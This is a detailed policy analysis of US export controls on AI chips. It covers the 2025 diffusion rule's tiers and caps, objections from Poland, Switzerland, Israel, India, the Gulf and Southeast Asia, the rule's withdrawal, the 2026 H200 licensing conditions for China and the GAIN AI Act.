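For a customer in a Tier 2 country, renting was often the easiest way to get a lot of computing power. For example, the Polish company that could not get all of its 10,000 GB300s could rent the missing 2,100 from an American cloud company in Warsaw. The chips would be in Poland and could serve Polish users quickly, but they would not count against Poland's cap. The company would need neither a license nor the money to buy them.

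The Biden administration argued that the rule widened access. The White House said that universal status, granted on a "global and enduring basis," would let trusted companies expand quickly, and that companies with national status could serve local, government and regional customers. In the preamble to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials added that AI could improve access to health care, education and food if validated companies ran it securely.

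Whether the rule widened access depends on the country. Saudi companies already needed licenses for top AI chips, so a single approval with a published allowance could have been an improvement for them. Polish companies had been able to buy the same chips freely, and the new approvals would have restored only part of what the cap took away.

The approvals also gave Washington a way to make other countries dependent on American technology, which Goujon and colleagues saw as one of its aims. If Washington or a host government ended an arrangement between them, BIS could revoke the status of national companies in that country and stop universal companies from operating there. The country could then have lost both its approved local companies' access to new chips and its American cloud services.

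In such a dispute, a Polish company that had bought its chips would still have them, even if BIS refused to license any more, while one that rented would have only a contract. The American owner could raise the price or decline to renew. It could also move the chips out of Poland after notifying BIS, and the rule did not require it to consult the Polish government. Renting could be a serious disadvantage in a shortage, when other customers might pay far more for the same chips.

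National status fell between owning chips and renting them. The company owned its chips, but it could use them only in its own approved facilities and had to give BIS its customer list. Many governments want more control than this arrangement allowed. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes how control over AI within a country's borders has gone from a niche concern to a widely shared priority.

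The rule also mostly favored big American companies. According to *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet dominate a cloud market worth $600 billion. Their large stocks of chips in the United States would have given them large allowances abroad, and they could have spread the cost of the security conditions over many data centers. A new American company that wanted to build mainly in Malaysia could hardly have used universal status.

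However, smaller companies from Tier 1 could have applied for national status instead. By 2027, any company with less than about 4.6 million H100-equivalents would have been allowed more in one country under national status than under universal status. And only American companies had to keep half of their computing power in the United States. The big American companies' clearest advantage was over local competitors in Tier 2 countries. One universal approval let them build in about 150 countries, while a local company needed national status in each country or had to compete for a share of that country's cap.

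## Why allies and partners objected, and how the rule was withdrawn

The Biden administration had only a week left when it issued the diffusion rule, so most foreign governments took their complaints to the Trump administration. No cap had yet limited any purchase. Governments objected to how the rule ranked them and to the prospect of needing Washington's permission in later years.

### The European Union and Poland

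The rule put ten EU members in Tier 1 and seventeen in Tier 2. The European Commission, which conducts trade policy for the whole EU, protested on the day of the announcement. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, issued by its commissioners for technology and trade, called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk." The commissioners wrote that they had already complained to Biden's officials and would take the matter up with the next administration.

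The split caused a particular problem for the EU, whose single market normally lets companies sell goods across internal borders. A French company that imported chips under the Tier 1 exception had to promise not to pass them to anyone in Poland without permission. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, three countries in Tier 2, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Members of the European Parliament raised the same objection with the Commission in February, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

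Poland protested and then lobbied for a higher tier. Krzysztof Gawkowski, its deputy prime minister and digital minister, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said Washington had not told Poland beforehand. He complained that US officials did not understand that they had "a loyal ally," the state news agency PAP reported in *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). The foreign ministry called in the US ambassador two days after the announcement. He promised further consultations, according to the ministry's *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025).

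Yet Poland did not expect to run short. Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, said the country would use less than 10% of its limit in 2025, which means fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. In CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025), he said the limit would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next, but he worried that the "arbitrary nature" of American decisions made it hard to plan further ahead. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish research institute PISM, also predicted little effect in the short term, but said the rule could later hinder Polish companies in developing advanced models.

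By March Standerski saw "a big chance" that Poland would reach Tier 1. In a Reuters story on the website Froggyweb, he said the Biden administration had never given Poland a specific reason for its place in Tier 2, but that talks with the new administration were "very constructive." Gawkowski had raised the issue with Vice President JD Vance in Paris. The rule had no procedure for moving a country to Tier 1, so Standerski was counting on the new administration to rewrite it.

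The Polish government also announced a project to attract chip companies and strengthen the country's technological sovereignty, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). The rule may have had little influence on the project, since the government had announced billions of zlotys in technology spending at about the time the rule came out.

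### Switzerland and Israel

Switzerland's economic affairs secretariat hired the Washington law firm Akin Gump to lobby for the return of full access to AI chips, Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reported in April 2025. Swissinfo also reported that the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, had already told a newspaper he would try to get the US decision overturned. By April Switzerland also faced a threatened 31% US tariff on its exports, and newspapers reported that Akin Gump's contract covered lobbying on that too.

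As in Poland, Switzerland's immediate need for chips was small. The Swiss national supercomputer, Alps, has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, equal to a little over a fifth of the country cap if each counts as one H100. Switzerland had installed them before 2025, so they would not have used up any of the cap. An associate director of the supercomputing center told Swissinfo that the center had enough chips for now, but that lasting restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. BIS had published no caps for those years.

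In February 2025 Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu met Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, and asked for a waiver. Lutnick made no promises, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025), and a senior administration official told the outlet, "We can't start making exceptions right now." Axios judged that the immediate harm was mostly to Israel's reputation. Israeli finance officials were also holding talks related to an unfinished agreement with the United States on sharing AI and quantum technology, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* (2025).

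### India, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

India's government said publicly only that it was evaluating the rule's effects, Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025) reported three days after the announcement. A month later, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and Trump agreed to draw up a joint plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. The diffusion rule was an obstacle to that plan, and Indian and American officials, companies and researchers discussed it at a meeting in April.

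Chaudhuri and Mohanty (2025) summarized that meeting in *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*, written for the think tank Carnegie India. An executive from a US chip company predicted that India would soon exceed its cap, and participants worried that the 7% limit would restrict American cloud companies that already had large operations there. The participants accepted the rule's security aims but wanted BIS to set each country's cap by population, use of AI and "friendliness" to the United States. If India had received the same cap per person as Poland, its cap would have been much higher, at about 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

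India may also have changed its plans. After the withdrawal, Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) suggested that a minister's talk of producing Indian AI chips by 2029 could be a response to American attempts at control. This is an outside interpretation of the government's motives. The article also advised the government to reconsider its own chip purchases, now that Indian companies could buy all they needed.

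The United Arab Emirates used promised investment to bargain. Its national security adviser, Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who also chairs G42, dined with Trump on March 18. Three days later the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Adamson (2025), in *The UAE’s Trump-Era AI Strategy*, thought the May deadline gave the UAE a chance to use the pledge to get the rule withdrawn or its own status improved, though the pledge's conditions were unpublished. The UAE had needed licenses for top AI chips since 2023, so it wanted more than a return to its earlier position. Harithas had even expected it to welcome the diffusion rule's clearer terms. In May the two governments announced a partnership that included a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE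 AI Acceleration Partnership*.

Malaysia had the most to lose but chose to wait. In The Star's *US AI chip export restrictions will not impact Malaysia's existing data centres* (2025), Deputy Trade Minister Liew Chin Tong said existing data centers were safe and the government would talk to the incoming administration. He soon faced pressure over smuggling. In March, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that Malaysian ministers had formed a task force to tighten oversight. In July, after the rule's withdrawal, Malaysia imposed its own controls on AI chips leaving or passing through the country, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

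Singapore planned to work within the rule. Tan (2025), a trade minister, told Parliament in *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* that the government would help local companies apply for national validated end user status and make sure American cloud companies could keep operating in Singapore. Tan also said Washington had not specified what a country must do to change tiers. The foreign minister, Balakrishnan (2025), in *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, declined to discuss chip numbers because doing so could weaken Singapore's negotiating position. He also said Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although BIS wanted roughly that kind of enforcement from a government before it would raise a cap.

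### The case against the rule

American companies complained before most governments did. Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret," as quoted by The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected that the rule capped exports to "many fast-growing and strategically vital markets" (Combs, 2025, *Microsoft urges Trump to loosen AI chip restrictions for UAE, Saudi Arabia*). He said Tier 2 customers were worried about their future supply and warned that China could gain an advantage like the one it had won in 5G mobile networks.

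Oracle, a smaller cloud company, objected specifically to the 7% limit, which Harithas expected it to exceed with a planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia. Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck also asked why Israel and Yemen were in the same tier, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist.

These companies stood to lose business, though probably in different ways. Nvidia could have sold other buyers many of the chips that Malaysia could not import, at least while demand exceeded supply, but Oracle could not have moved a half-built data center. A cap would have cost Nvidia more if chips had become plentiful, or if customers who had hit one limit had begun looking for other suppliers.

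The think-tank critics were more concerned with the effect on allies. Harithas thought Poland and the Baltic states would be bitter, but he saw a slow drift away from American technology as the greater danger. He described a "Third Way," in which a group of Tier 2 countries might together develop chips and software good enough for most purposes, without trying to match the best American products. He also noted that the rule exempted published model weights, which would give developers in these countries a reason to publish their models or build on other people's. China already contributed more open models than anyone else.

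Just before the rule was withdrawn, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argued for repairing it. They proposed moving Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU into the favored group, telling other countries that they could earn a place there, and giving India a higher cap. They also wanted to drop the 7% limit, which they thought added little security beyond the other conditions cloud companies already had to meet. But they wanted to cut the small-order limit from 1,700 H100-equivalents to about 300, because a smuggler could set up several shell companies and collect an allowance for each.

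### The case for the rule

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, defended the rule most fully. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department in April, argued that Chinese buyers were getting chips through shell companies in third countries. The company said Washington needed a worldwide license requirement because smugglers could get around restrictions on certain countries by moving to others. It urged the department not to pause the rule for revisions, because Chinese firms were already stockpiling chips ahead of the May deadline.

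In one of its two smuggling examples, a South Korean company sent China 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million. That is about $226 each, when an H100 cost roughly $25,000, so these were not top AI chips. South Korea was also in Tier 1. The other example is more relevant. Prosecutors in Singapore alleged a $390 million scheme involving servers with Nvidia chips, which Anthropic linked to DeepSeek. At the price the company gave for H100s, that sum would buy about 16,600 of them, a third of Singapore's cap. A cap alone would not have stopped the scheme, because BIS would still have had to spot the false buyer when it reviewed the license application.

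Anthropic also wanted the government to use chips as leverage. It proposed that countries at high risk of smuggling sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with those of the United States, prevent smuggling and remote access by China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. Countries with good security could move up a tier. Like Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Anthropic wanted a lower small-order limit.

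Anthropic also argued that chips and electrical equipment were so scarce that companies could not build AI data centers both in the United States and overseas in the near term. It supported the caps partly because they would direct the building to America. Under this argument, a country cap gives American buyers first claim on a limited supply, a reason the Biden administration had not offered. Anthropic stood to benefit because it needed chips in the United States.

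The Washington think tank CNAS was more cautious. Its *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) supported the rule's security aims but acknowledged that the rule's complexity had caused "substantial concern among international partners." CNAS wanted to keep something like a cap for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which it thought could overtake the United States in AI, while letting small quantities of chips flow easily everywhere. It also wanted to keep the controls on model weights, or else require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

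Both groups of supporters had a point about remote access. Harithas, a critic of the rule, reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027, about 18% of the country's projected total.

### Would buyers have turned to Chinese chips?

The critics' warning about China assumed that Chinese companies would have good chips to sell, but in 2025 they had few. Harithas put Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and did not expect it to fill the gap in the short term. According to Anthropic, Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second and drew 750 watts, while Nvidia's GB200 performed 2,500 trillion and drew 1,200 watts. The GB200 was therefore more than three times as fast and twice as energy-efficient.

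Huawei could make up for slower chips by connecting more of them, and a Gulf state with cheap energy might have tolerated the extra power use. Making enough chips was harder. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20% of Huawei's earlier 910B chips were free of defects. Chinese AI companies were stockpiling and smuggling American chips, so Huawei had plenty of unmet demand to fill at home before it could supply Malaysia or Poland.

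The Gulf, where older license requirements continued after BIS dropped the diffusion rule, is the closest thing to a test of how buyers would respond. Approvals were slow, and the first large ones came only in November 2025, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). While waiting for approval, the head of the Saudi AI company Humain promised US officials that it would not buy Huawei equipment, Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reported. G42 had earlier removed up to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, according to Adamson. Restrictions pushed both companies away from Chinese suppliers, at least in what they promised.

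But both expected large deliveries of American chips in return. A country that had reached its cap and failed to negotiate a higher one could have expected no more large deliveries until 2028, and would have had less reason to refuse Huawei. American officials also made Huawei chips riskier to use. The day they announced the withdrawal, they issued guidance on how an existing US prohibition applied to advanced Chinese chips, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). The prohibition bars companies from dealing in goods they know have broken US export rules.

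The prediction of a quick switch was therefore wrong for 2025, and Gulf companies' behavior since then does not support it. The slower drift that Harithas described is still possible. Polish and Indian plans for domestic chip industries are consistent with that drift, but many governments want such industries anyway.

### How BIS withdrew the rule

The new administration first considered changing the rule. Officials discussed cutting the small-order limit to 500 H100-equivalents, according to Calcalist. In early May 2025 a Commerce Department spokeswoman called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one. Calcalist reported that officials thought the tiers were "unenforceable" and were considering a worldwide licensing system based on agreements with individual governments. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that the State and Commerce Departments did not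 have enough staff to negotiate dozens of such agreements at once.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the withdrawal on May 13, two days before exporters had to comply. BIS gave two main reasons in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025): the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply the rule. BIS promised to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement.

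Trump was starting a tour of the Gulf that day. His AI adviser, David Sacks, told an investment forum in Riyadh that the rule had "literally restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology," Reuters reported. The Republican-led House Select Committee on China, however, warned that new chip deals with Gulf states, without a rule in place, would give China a way around US controls, according to The National (2025).

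It is hard to tell how much the foreign protests contributed to the rule's withdrawal. BIS cited the damage to relations, but Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle also wanted changes, and the administration was happy to discard a Biden policy. No country moved up a tier before BIS dropped the whole rule, and Israel's direct request was refused. The protests show that allies will object to a low rank well before they lose any chips because of it. They are much weaker evidence of what a government would do after BIS had refused its companies or hospitals chips they needed, because no government was ever in that position.

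For the next 18 months, the rule remained in the regulations. An announcement could stop enforcement, but BIS had to publish a new rule to change the text. On a plain reading, a seller shipping 5,000 H100s to a Polish company in early 2026 still needed a license that BIS had said it would not demand. Morrison Foerster notes that companies also could not tell whether parts of the rule that had restated older BIS guidance still applied.

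BIS filed the formal rescission on November 16, 2026, which took effect on November 19. The rescission removed the worldwide license requirement and, with it, the country caps. BIS also deleted several license exceptions and the control on model weights. It kept the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

Polish and Swiss buyers formally face the same rules as before January 2025. Saudi buyers again need a license under the older requirement. The Commerce Department lifted that requirement for the UAE in July 2026 by moving the country into the same export group as longstanding NATO allies, according to Just Security. Malaysia and Singapore fared worse because the rule that abolished their caps also put them on a new list of five countries that need licenses for advanced chips.

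## The 2026 limit on H200 sales to China and proposals to serve US buyers first

The diffusion rule had not been repealed, though it was unenforced, when BIS adopted a different kind of limit on chip exports. From January 15, 2026, companies could apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China if they put American buyers first. President Trump had promised to allow these sales after a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for them for months. Congress had debated the GAIN AI Act throughout the autumn, which would have written a similar priority into law.

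Earlier chip controls depended on who would get the chips and how they might use them. The January rule and the GAIN AI Act added another reason to refuse an export: a shortage of chips for American buyers. US regulations have long restricted exports of a few other goods, such as unprocessed western red cedar, because of domestic shortages, but BIS had not applied this reasoning to AI chips. Anthropic had used the shortage argument to defend the diffusion rule in 2025. BIS still presented the January conditions as national security measures.

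### The conditions on quantity and supply

To have an application reviewed case by case, a seller must certify that it meets several conditions. One is that a model's total exports to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States for use there. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts US shipments from the model's first commercial delivery to the date of the application. Every H200 has the same TPP, so counting chips gives the same ratio as counting TPP.

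The seller must also show that the exports would not delay any existing or new order from an American customer. This condition covers orders for any of the seller's "advanced-node integrated circuits," not only the model it wants to export. Read literally, it covers orders for Nvidia's gaming chips. The rule allows for "normal lead times," the usual wait between order and delivery.

Finally, the exports must not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. The rule does not limit this to the seller's own products, so Nvidia could fail the test by taking a production slot at TSMC that AMD would have used for American customers.

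Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample of the chips. An H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the United States to reach the laboratory, and the day before the rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on importing it. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the testing requirement may also get around the US Constitution's ban on taxing exports by letting the government tax the chips as imports.

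### A ceiling of about 850,000 chips

CNAS used sales data compiled by Epoch AI to estimate how many chips the ratio would allow to be sold to China. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H200. CNAS estimated that about two million of these were H200s, which came out later than the H100. It assumed that 85% of the H200s, or 1.7 million, had gone to American customers, which gives a ceiling of 850,000. Including AMD's eligible chip, the MI325X, which had sold far fewer units, raised the ceiling to about 890,000 H200-equivalents.

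The 85% figure is rough because CNAS took it from the American share of all AI computing power outside China in early 2025, which may differ from the American share of H200 sales. But the ceiling does not depend heavily on the exact share. If only 75% of H200s had gone to American customers, it would still be 750,000.

Either number is far larger than anything the diffusion rule offered to most friendly countries. The total TPP of 850,000 H200s is 17 times Poland's country cap. CNAS expected China's own factories to produce the equivalent of only about 390,000 H200s in 2026. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that DeepSeek could in theory serve more than 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s.

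IAPS, an AI policy think tank, also expected the ceiling to rise. Its *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* started from CNAS's estimate and added 150,000 H200-equivalents a quarter until American customers moved to newer chips. That increase would require American customers to buy another 300,000 each quarter. IAPS based its forecast on Nvidia's production in 2024, when Hopper chips were the best it sold. Hopper sales then fell sharply as customers switched to the newer Blackwell generation, so CNAS's assumption that the ceiling would barely move seems more realistic.

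The ratio applies to each chip model separately, so it favors older chips. A chip designed only for China would have no US sales, so its ceiling would be zero. The ceiling is highest for models that Americans bought in large numbers, even if they no longer buy them.

The ratio also counts all past sales, so the ceiling never falls. If TSMC stopped producing chips, Nvidia could still export as many H200s in total under the ratio as before, as long as it had them in stock. A ceiling based on the current year's sales would fall with supply. In a shortage, only the tests for delayed orders and diverted foundry capacity would protect American buyers.

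### No exports while an American order is waiting

Suppose a company makes 100,000 chips a quarter and American customers order 80,000. It can export the other 20,000 without delaying American orders. If output falls by a tenth, to 90,000, its exports must fall by half, to 10,000. If output falls by a fifth, to 80,000, American customers still receive their full orders, but exports stop. Exports would also stop if output stayed the same and American orders rose to 100,000.

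The two limits can be combined. Let U be the number of chips the company has ever shipped to American customers, X the number it has already exported to China, S its output this quarter, and D its American orders, including backlog. This quarter it can export at most the smaller of U/2 − X and S − D, or nothing if that figure is negative. If the company in the example had sold a million chips at home and none in China, the ratio would allow 500,000 exports, but the no-delay test would allow only 20,000.

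Exports might not resume as soon as output recovered. Suppose a bad quarter leaves American customers waiting for 30,000 chips. Output then returns to 100,000 a quarter, while new American orders stay at 80,000. In the first quarter of recovery, the spare 20,000 chips go to the waiting customers. In the second, 10,000 fill the remaining backlog and the company can export the other 10,000. A strict no-delay test permits no exports until the backlog is cleared, because any chip that could fill a waiting American order would delay that order if it were sent abroad.

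The allowance for normal lead times makes the actual test looser. If customers usually wait six months for a new AI chip, a six-month queue does not count as a delay, which gives sellers a reason to quote long waits. The test also would not stop a company from exporting finished chips that no American customer wanted, so an unsold stock of H200s could pass.

New production is much harder to justify, and Nvidia said it was making more H200s for Chinese customers. CNAS notes that the H200 uses the same TSMC manufacturing process and packaging as the Blackwell chips that American customers were waiting for. TSMC's chief executive had said its advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand. SK Hynix had sold all the high-bandwidth memory it could make in 2026, and Micron could supply only half to two-thirds of what its main customers wanted. Given these shortages, CNAS wrote that the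 supply test "seems impossible to credibly meet."

### Why the certificates are hard to check

BIS can check the ratio against sales records, although it still has to trust the seller about which chips customers used in the United States. The other two tests depend on what would have happened without the exports, so to catch a false certificate, officials would have to work out why a particular order was late.

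IAPS argued that BIS had no reliable way to do this. An American customer whose order was late could complain, but it would have to show that exports to China caused the delay. The foundry test is even harder to enforce, because only the foundries know how they divide their capacity, and they have nothing to gain by reporting it. Sellers have a strong incentive to certify whatever the rule requires.

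Customers may also be reluctant to complain about a supplier they depend on. None of the leading AI developers took a formal public position on the GAIN AI Act. In Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said that an AI company that wants Nvidia chips does not want to speak out because Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line." If he is right, BIS cannot count on customers to report violations, even though they are best placed to do so.

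BIS may not have been checking very carefully either. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### What BIS approved and what Nvidia shipped

License applications are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used his legal authority to publish those for AI chip sales to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips there, nearly four times CNAS's estimate of the ceiling. BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War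 lists as Chinese military companies.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives a total close to CNAS's 890,000, but the mix of chips is surprising. It lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and 43,000 for Baidu. It also lists four approvals of 75,000 AMD chips each, or 300,000 in total, for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent and for DiDi and Kuaishou. On CNAS's figures, AMD's ceiling for the MI325X would have been only about 41,000 H200-equivalents.

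AMD may have sold more chips to US buyers than CNAS thought, or some of the approvals may have been for other models. BIS may have approved more than the ratio allowed because it expected buyers to buy only some of the chips it licensed. If none of these explanations is right, it is hard to see how BIS could have applied the ratio to AMD.

BIS also approved these sales between December 2025 and May 2026, when TSMC and the memory makers could not meet demand, so it was probably not interpreting the no-delay and foundry tests strictly. The alternative is that Nvidia and AMD had several hundred thousand finished chips that no American customer wanted, which fits poorly with Nvidia's decision to make more.

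Few of the approved chips reached China. The approvals were listed in the May 11 records as "Approved, not shipped." In July, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had arrived in mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

The Chinese government was partly responsible. According to CNAS, Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, and Chinese technology companies heard that they should not buy them "unless necessary." ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries only in August, under Chinese import licenses issued case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

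In the quarter that ended on October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products. At $30,000 a chip, the price implied by IAPS's estimate of tariff revenue, that is about 80,000 H200s, less than a tenth of the ceiling. Colette Kress, who had just replaced Huang as interim chief executive, said in November that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). China's import policy seems to have limited Nvidia's sales much more than the American ratio did.

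### The GAIN AI Act

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, proposed the GAIN AI Act in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. They were responding to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell China the H20, the weaker chip with fast memory that the diffusion rule had left uncapped. Their definition of an advanced chip included memory bandwidth, so it covered the H20.

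The *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2025) would require a company to announce the price and quantity before selling AI chips to an arms-embargoed country. Americans would then have at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the seller would have to give them priority over the foreign buyer. BIS would set up an online portal for these offers, where small buyers could combine their requests to match the full quantity.

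The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for the same or a comparable chip, that it did not expect the export to cause a backlog or reduce production for Americans, and that it was not giving foreigners better terms. BIS would have to deny the license if the certification was missing.

This backlog certificate is much stricter than the right of first refusal, which alone would let the seller export any chips that no American customer claimed within the 15 days. Because of the certificate requirement, one American customer waiting for a comparable chip could block the sale, even if that customer did not want the chips on offer. The September text did not define a backlog, so any unmet request might have counted.

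The U.S. Senate's standalone *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) was more precise. It counted only documented requests that specified quantity, price and delivery time, and only if the seller had failed or would fail to deliver within the usual period. A seller would also have to consider whether a backlog was possible in the next 12 months, based on what it knew and had told investors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), introduced on October 31, had nearly the same tests.

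The versions differed more in the countries they covered. The September amendment required a license for AI chip exports to any country outside BIS country groups A:4, A:5 and A:6. These groups include most US allies, such as Poland, Switzerland and Israel, as well as India, but not Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department can change the groups itself, so it could have exempted more countries without going back to Congress.

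Under the amendment, a Malaysian buyer would have needed a license but would not have had to wait behind US buyers. US buyers would have had priority only over sales to arms-embargoed countries and to countries that US intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, an embargoed country's military or intelligence facility. Some of these host countries are on good terms with Washington. Djibouti, for example, has both a Chinese naval base and an American one.

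The standalone bills dropped the worldwide license requirement and the provision on foreign bases, so allies no longer needed an exemption. The table compares the bills with the amendment and the January rule.

| | September 2025 amendment | Standalone Senate and House bills | January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New license requirement | All countries outside groups A:4, A:5 and A:6 | Arms-embargoed and similarly restricted countries, Hong Kong and Macau, and companies based in any of them | None; China and Macau already needed licenses |
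| Foreign buyers who rank behind Americans | Those in arms-embargoed countries and countries hosting their bases | All those who need a license under the bills | Those in China and Macau |
| Quantity limit | None | None | 50% of the model's past US shipments |
| Result if the seller does not certify | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |

Both standalone bills would also have let "trusted" American companies send chips to their own data centers in most foreign countries without a license. To qualify, a company would have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The bills would have restored this requirement from the diffusion rule, but not the rule's 7% limit for a single country.

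Both bills would have moved American buyers as a group up the queue, but neither would have let officials ration chips among them. If Microsoft and a university both wanted the last 1,000 chips, Nvidia would decide who got them.

The bills and the January rule also gave allies no protection from competition with China. CNAS made this point about the rule, which considers only American supply. Once Nvidia had served its American customers, it could fill a Chinese order while a Japanese one waited. Washington would not be refusing Japan chips in that case, but it would be if it gave American buyers the same priority over all exports.

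### The argument over the Act

Supporters of the Act argued that chips sold to China were chips Americans could not buy. Gregory Allen of CSIS said that since 2022 demand had exceeded the number of chips TSMC could make for Nvidia. Any chips Nvidia had sold to China would therefore have left fewer for buyers elsewhere, especially in the United States. Huang had seemed to agree when he told investors that "everything is sold out," although Nvidia later distinguished between chip sales and cloud rentals.

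Nvidia replied that the bill tried to "solve a problem that does not exist." It said H20 sales had no effect on its supply of other products. The technology analyst Paul Triolo questioned whether there was a shortage, since long waits might be normal for this kind of order. He also thought strong demand for rented chips did not prove that Nvidia could not supply new ones.

Nvidia's claim about the H20 was weak. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the Act, pointed out that the chips for China and for American customers used the same components and came from the same factories. Nvidia could in theory have used that capacity to make more Blackwells. Triolo's doubts were more reasonable in the autumn of 2025, but later reports from TSMC and the memory makers left little doubt that supply was short.

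If Allen was right, the Act would have cost Nvidia few sales in the short run. While chips were scarce, other customers would have bought those that China could not, and once chips were plentiful, there would have been no backlog to block exports. The larger risk to Nvidia was losing its position in China, because Chinese customers who could buy only when no American was waiting would have had good reason to switch to Huawei.

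The White House was concerned about that too. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, urged senators to remove the Act from the defense bill because he thought keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips was more important than limiting sales. He could argue this while acknowledging the shortage, but it meant accepting that some Americans might wait longer for chips so that Nvidia could keep its Chinese customers.

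The Senate nevertheless included the Act in the defense bill it passed in October 2025, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the final version that December. A few weeks later, the administration put its own tests for delayed orders and diverted capacity into the January rule. BIS could interpret those tests loosely or change them at any time, and CNAS called the rule a statement of current policy "rather than a hard constraint." The Act, by contrast, would have required BIS to deny any application without a certificate.

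In July 2026 Banks got another, simpler bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's next defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, regardless of how many chips American buyers had. On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the final text, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

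## Negotiated volumes for large buyers: the Gulf approvals and the withdrawn 2026 draft

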